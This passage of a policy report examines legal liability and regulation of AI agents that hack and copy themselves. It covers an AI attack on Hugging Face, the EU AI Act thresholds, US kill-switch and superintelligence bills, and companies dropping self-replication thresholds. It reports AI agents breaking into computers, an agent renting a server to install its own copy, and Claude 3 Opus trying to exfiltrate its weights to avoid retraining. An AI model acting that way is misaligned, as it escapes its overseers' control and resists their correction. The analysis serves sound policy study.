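Lawyers have considered how this gap affects the case of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could be liable under the Act when its agents broke in "with no direct human instruction". According to Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the present law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that reports on the incident would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI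 agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". However, the law does not treat software as an employee.

Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know. This is a good argument for calling later incidents reckless, but it is weaker under present law, because knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from intending a particular break-in. It fits a civil lawsuit better, where a victim may need to show only that the company was careless. In Tucker (2026), *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti compares such a company to a tiger's owner who puts no lock on the cage.

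Self-copying also makes it harder to hold someone responsible. Hacking law doesn't apply to an agent that rents a server with its own money and installs a copy there, because the agent hasn't broken into anything. After several generations, the person who launched the first agent may be hard to identify and may have had no contact with the copy that did the damage.

Some proposals would change who is responsible. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the hacking law to "AI agent operators". Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model law that would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable for catastrophes they cause, so victims would not have to prove intent or carelessness. The model law would not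 help victims of a worm that causes ordinary losses.

### Laws and bills that mention self-replication

Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks that large general-purpose models may pose. A recital explains a law but imposes no duties. The duties are in article 55, which requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most powerful models, protect those models against theft and report serious incidents.

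A code of practice from July 2025 gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that use it must examine loss of control as one of four main risks, and the code lists self-replication among the capabilities they should consider. It does not set a success rate at which a company must hold a model back.

These duties may also miss the models that have copied themselves most successfully. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the parameters times the training tokens. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.6-27B on 36 trillion tokens, as it did the earlier Qwen3 models, the result is

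6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴,

or a little over half the threshold. Yet this is the model that copied itself across four machines. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it would have to decide to do so.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared laws and bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest US state proposals had failed, while modest ones that follow the industry's existing practice had passed. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including a model that evades their control, but it does not single out self-copying. A Senate bill, S.2938, would require the government to send Congress a plan for overseeing advanced AI, including a summary of test results on risks such as "self-replication capabilities", according to the text on congress.wiki.

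The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a U.S. House bill of July 2026, addresses shutdown more directly. It would require certain companies to be able to shut down their systems. The office of Rep. Lieu, the bill's sponsor, says these are the largest AI developers and that the government could order a shutdown after a serious incident. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports penalties of up to $2 million a day. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so the attack on Hugging Face apparently would not have allowed the government to order a shutdown.

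Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that a model might escape a shutdown by copying itself across the internet, and that models have already tried. The known attempts took place in tests. In one test that Air and colleagues cite, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents about a coming retraining that would make it comply with harmful requests. After this training, the model tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without it. A kill switch required by law would work only on copies that the company still controls.

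The broadest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention self-copying, but under the bill a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do, and that existing models already have some of the forbidden traits, according to the sponsors. The bill's criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, while the hacking law covers recklessness only after an intentional break-in.

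### Company thresholds

AI companies once treated self-copying as a reason for stricter safeguards. Pan and colleagues found that METR, OpenAI and Google DeepMind included it among the core dangerous capabilities in their risk models. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would require ASL-3, its third level of safeguards. Version 2.0, from October 2024, made it a "checkpoint", a result that requires closer study but not ASL-3 safeguards. Version 3.0, from 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, also moved self-replication from the tracked categories, which can delay a model's release, to a list of research topics.

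OpenAI tracks only risks that meet certain criteria, including that the harm is plausible, measurable and severe, and it judged that self-replication did not yet meet them all. Anthropic focused its autonomy thresholds on models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. Both companies test hacking skills separately, so a model able to break into other computers would still get attention.

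The Palisade results are a strong reason not to rely on those other tests. Newer Claude models improved mainly at installing the copy, so a test of hacking alone would have missed most of the change. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) still treats self-replication as a separate risk and tests whether agents copy themselves when threatened with termination.

The Fudan group raised another objection in December 2024. It reported that two open-weight models could already copy themselves, while OpenAI and Google were giving their own leading models the lowest risk rating for self-replication. A company's threshold applies only to its own releases. Neither Anthropic's threshold nor OpenAI's would have prevented the chain of copies across four machines, because Alibaba had already published the weights of the model that made it.
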